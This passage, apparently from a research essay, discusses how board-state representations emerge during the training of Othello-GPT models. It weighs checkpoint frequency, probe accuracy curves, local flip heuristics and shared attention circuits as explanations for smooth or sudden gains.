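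Chawla and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 1,000 steps. A flat start to the accuracy curve could partly reflect these small early updates, even with a copy saved at every step. Plotting accuracy against the sum of the learning rates so far, as well as against steps, would help separate this effect from a real delay.

Saving more checkpoints would take little storage. Capturing several points on a rise that lasts 500 steps requires a checkpoint about every 100 steps, or 200 checkpoints over the first 20,000 steps. Chawla and colleagues list their files at about 101 megabytes each, so the whole set would fill about 20 gigabytes. The activations used to train probes take far more space, but a researcher can delete them after fitting the probes for each checkpoint.

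### Loss and legal-move curves

The published evidence on the pace of learning in Othello includes no series of board probes, only curves for loss and predicted moves. Hazineh and colleagues plotted the training loss of five models of different sizes and regularly measured their legal-move rates on 500 games (29,500 predictions). The final rates ranged from 94.9%, for the model with one layer and one head, to 99.9%.

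A plateau in the legal-move rate is no evidence that the board representation has stopped changing. Li and colleagues' untrained network made legal moves about 7% of the time. A model can apparently climb from there to about 95% without using a board representation to choose its moves, since editing the representation in one-layer models did not change their moves to match. In a deep model, the board representation might therefore matter only for the last five percentage points, where the curve looks flat. In log-odds, however, going from 94.9% to 99.9% is about two fifths of the whole rise from 7%. Deep models needn't pass through a stage that resembles a one-layer model.

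Rofin and colleagues published loss and accuracy curves for two Othello runs, one normal and one with pre-caching blocked. The blocked run was much less stable, and instability can cause abrupt changes in loss that are unrelated to learning a new part of the board. They trained each model with only one seed, so there is no second run to check whether a change recurs. They also fitted board probes only to the finished models, so nobody can match a bend in either curve to a change in the model's representation of the board.

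The closest thing to a detailed probe series for a board game comes from AlphaZero. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's overall score rose between steps 16,000 and 128,000, a span of more than a hundred saved checkpoints, so the rise wasn't a jump at that resolution. But Stockfish's score is another average, because it combines many separate judgements, and probe accuracy may rise at a different pace in models trained on move lists.

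Such curves are scarce partly because researchers were mostly interested in finished networks. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described research into the inner workings of networks as, to a first approximation, entirely about the final network. He expected methods for understanding a finished network to extend naturally to networks in training. His suggestions that year for further work on Othello-GPT mostly concerned better probes and the finished model's circuits and neurons. He did propose training a new copy without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backup copies of circuits, but the aim was a cleaner final network. Several groups have since trained Othello models from scratch, and they too used board probes on the finished models.

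### Many local rules

How a trained network computes the board is indirect evidence of how that ability might develop. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) reports evidence that the 8-layer network uses many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. The neuron for A4, B4 and C4 in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* is one example. If training builds these rules one at a time, probe accuracy should rise in many small steps that look like a smooth curve.

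The board's geometry determines how many steps there could be. A move could flip 960 different runs, counting every pair of a playable square and an end square on the same line with at least one square between them. D4 lies inside 81 of these runs, C3 inside 64, A4 inside 24 and B1 inside 12. A corner lies inside none, so no player can flip a disc there.

Suppose flips account for 35 points of accuracy on D4, and each of its 81 runs contributes equally. Learning to handle one more run would then add less than half a point. In practice, short runs are more common than long ones, so they should contribute more, and one rule may cover several runs. Even so, the curve for D4 should be fairly smooth, while B1 could rise in a few visible steps. A corner should reach its final accuracy as soon as the network can tell who placed the disc there.

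*From States to Dynamics* tested its probes on 1,000 games. With that many games and 80% accuracy, the score for one square has a standard error of up to 1.3 points, depending on how strongly errors within a game are related. A 40-point jump would be detectable, but a half-point step may be too small to detect.

Squares can improve together even if the model learns a separate local rule for each one. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so some squares have identical statistics in random games. The four possible opening moves, D3, C4, E6 and F5, are one such group. Separate rules for these squares should form at similar times because they are equally useful for predicting the training data. Squares from different groups improving together would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

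jylin04 can't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm alongside its local rules. The post also describes a finished network, and a network could build many independent rules during a short period of training. Independence makes a smooth rise possible, but the rise will be smooth only if the rules form at different times.

### A circuit that serves every square

A sudden rise in probe accuracy across the whole board would be easier to explain if accuracy on every square depended on a single component forming. According to course notes by the Bau Lab, networks tend to learn simple features gradually, but composed circuits, in which one part relies on the output of another, can appear suddenly. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Each part of such a circuit may be of little use until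 the other exists. This generalisation comes from other networks, so it only makes a jump plausible in Othello.

The attention heads that separate the two players' moves are a good candidate for such a shared component. A linear probe can't recover which player placed an earlier disc unless the activations separate the two players' moves, and one pair of heads can do this for the whole board. If the pair formed quickly, accuracy on "mine" and "yours" would rise on all 60 playable squares at once.

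Flips could produce another jump in accuracy across many squares. A local rule can determine which discs the latest move flipped, but the network needs that information again on later turns, so attention has to carry it forward. A network might learn some of these rules before it has attention heads that can do this, and it would then get recent flips right but older ones wrong. Once the heads formed, probes could read the colours of discs flipped several moves earlier all over the board. Accuracy on corners would not improve at that point, because corner discs never flip.

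The "circuit sharing" that Rofin and colleagues describe happens across moves, not across squares. The network uses the same weights at every move, so a rule for D4 that it learns from positions around move 20 can also help at move 40. Nothing in the design makes a rule for A4, B4 and C4 apply to A5, B5 and C5. Circuit sharing therefore predicts that one square will improve at many move numbers together, but it predicts nothing about neighbouring squares, so it doesn't support a board-wide jump.

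Each account could be right about a different part of the curve. The heads that separate the players might quickly raise probe accuracy to about 81%, the accuracy of the no-flip board, and local flip rules might then raise it slowly towards 99.5%. In that case, corners would show only the fast rise, while central squares would also show the slow one. If different kinds of central squares instead made a second jump together while the corners stayed level, that would suggest a shared circuit for flips.
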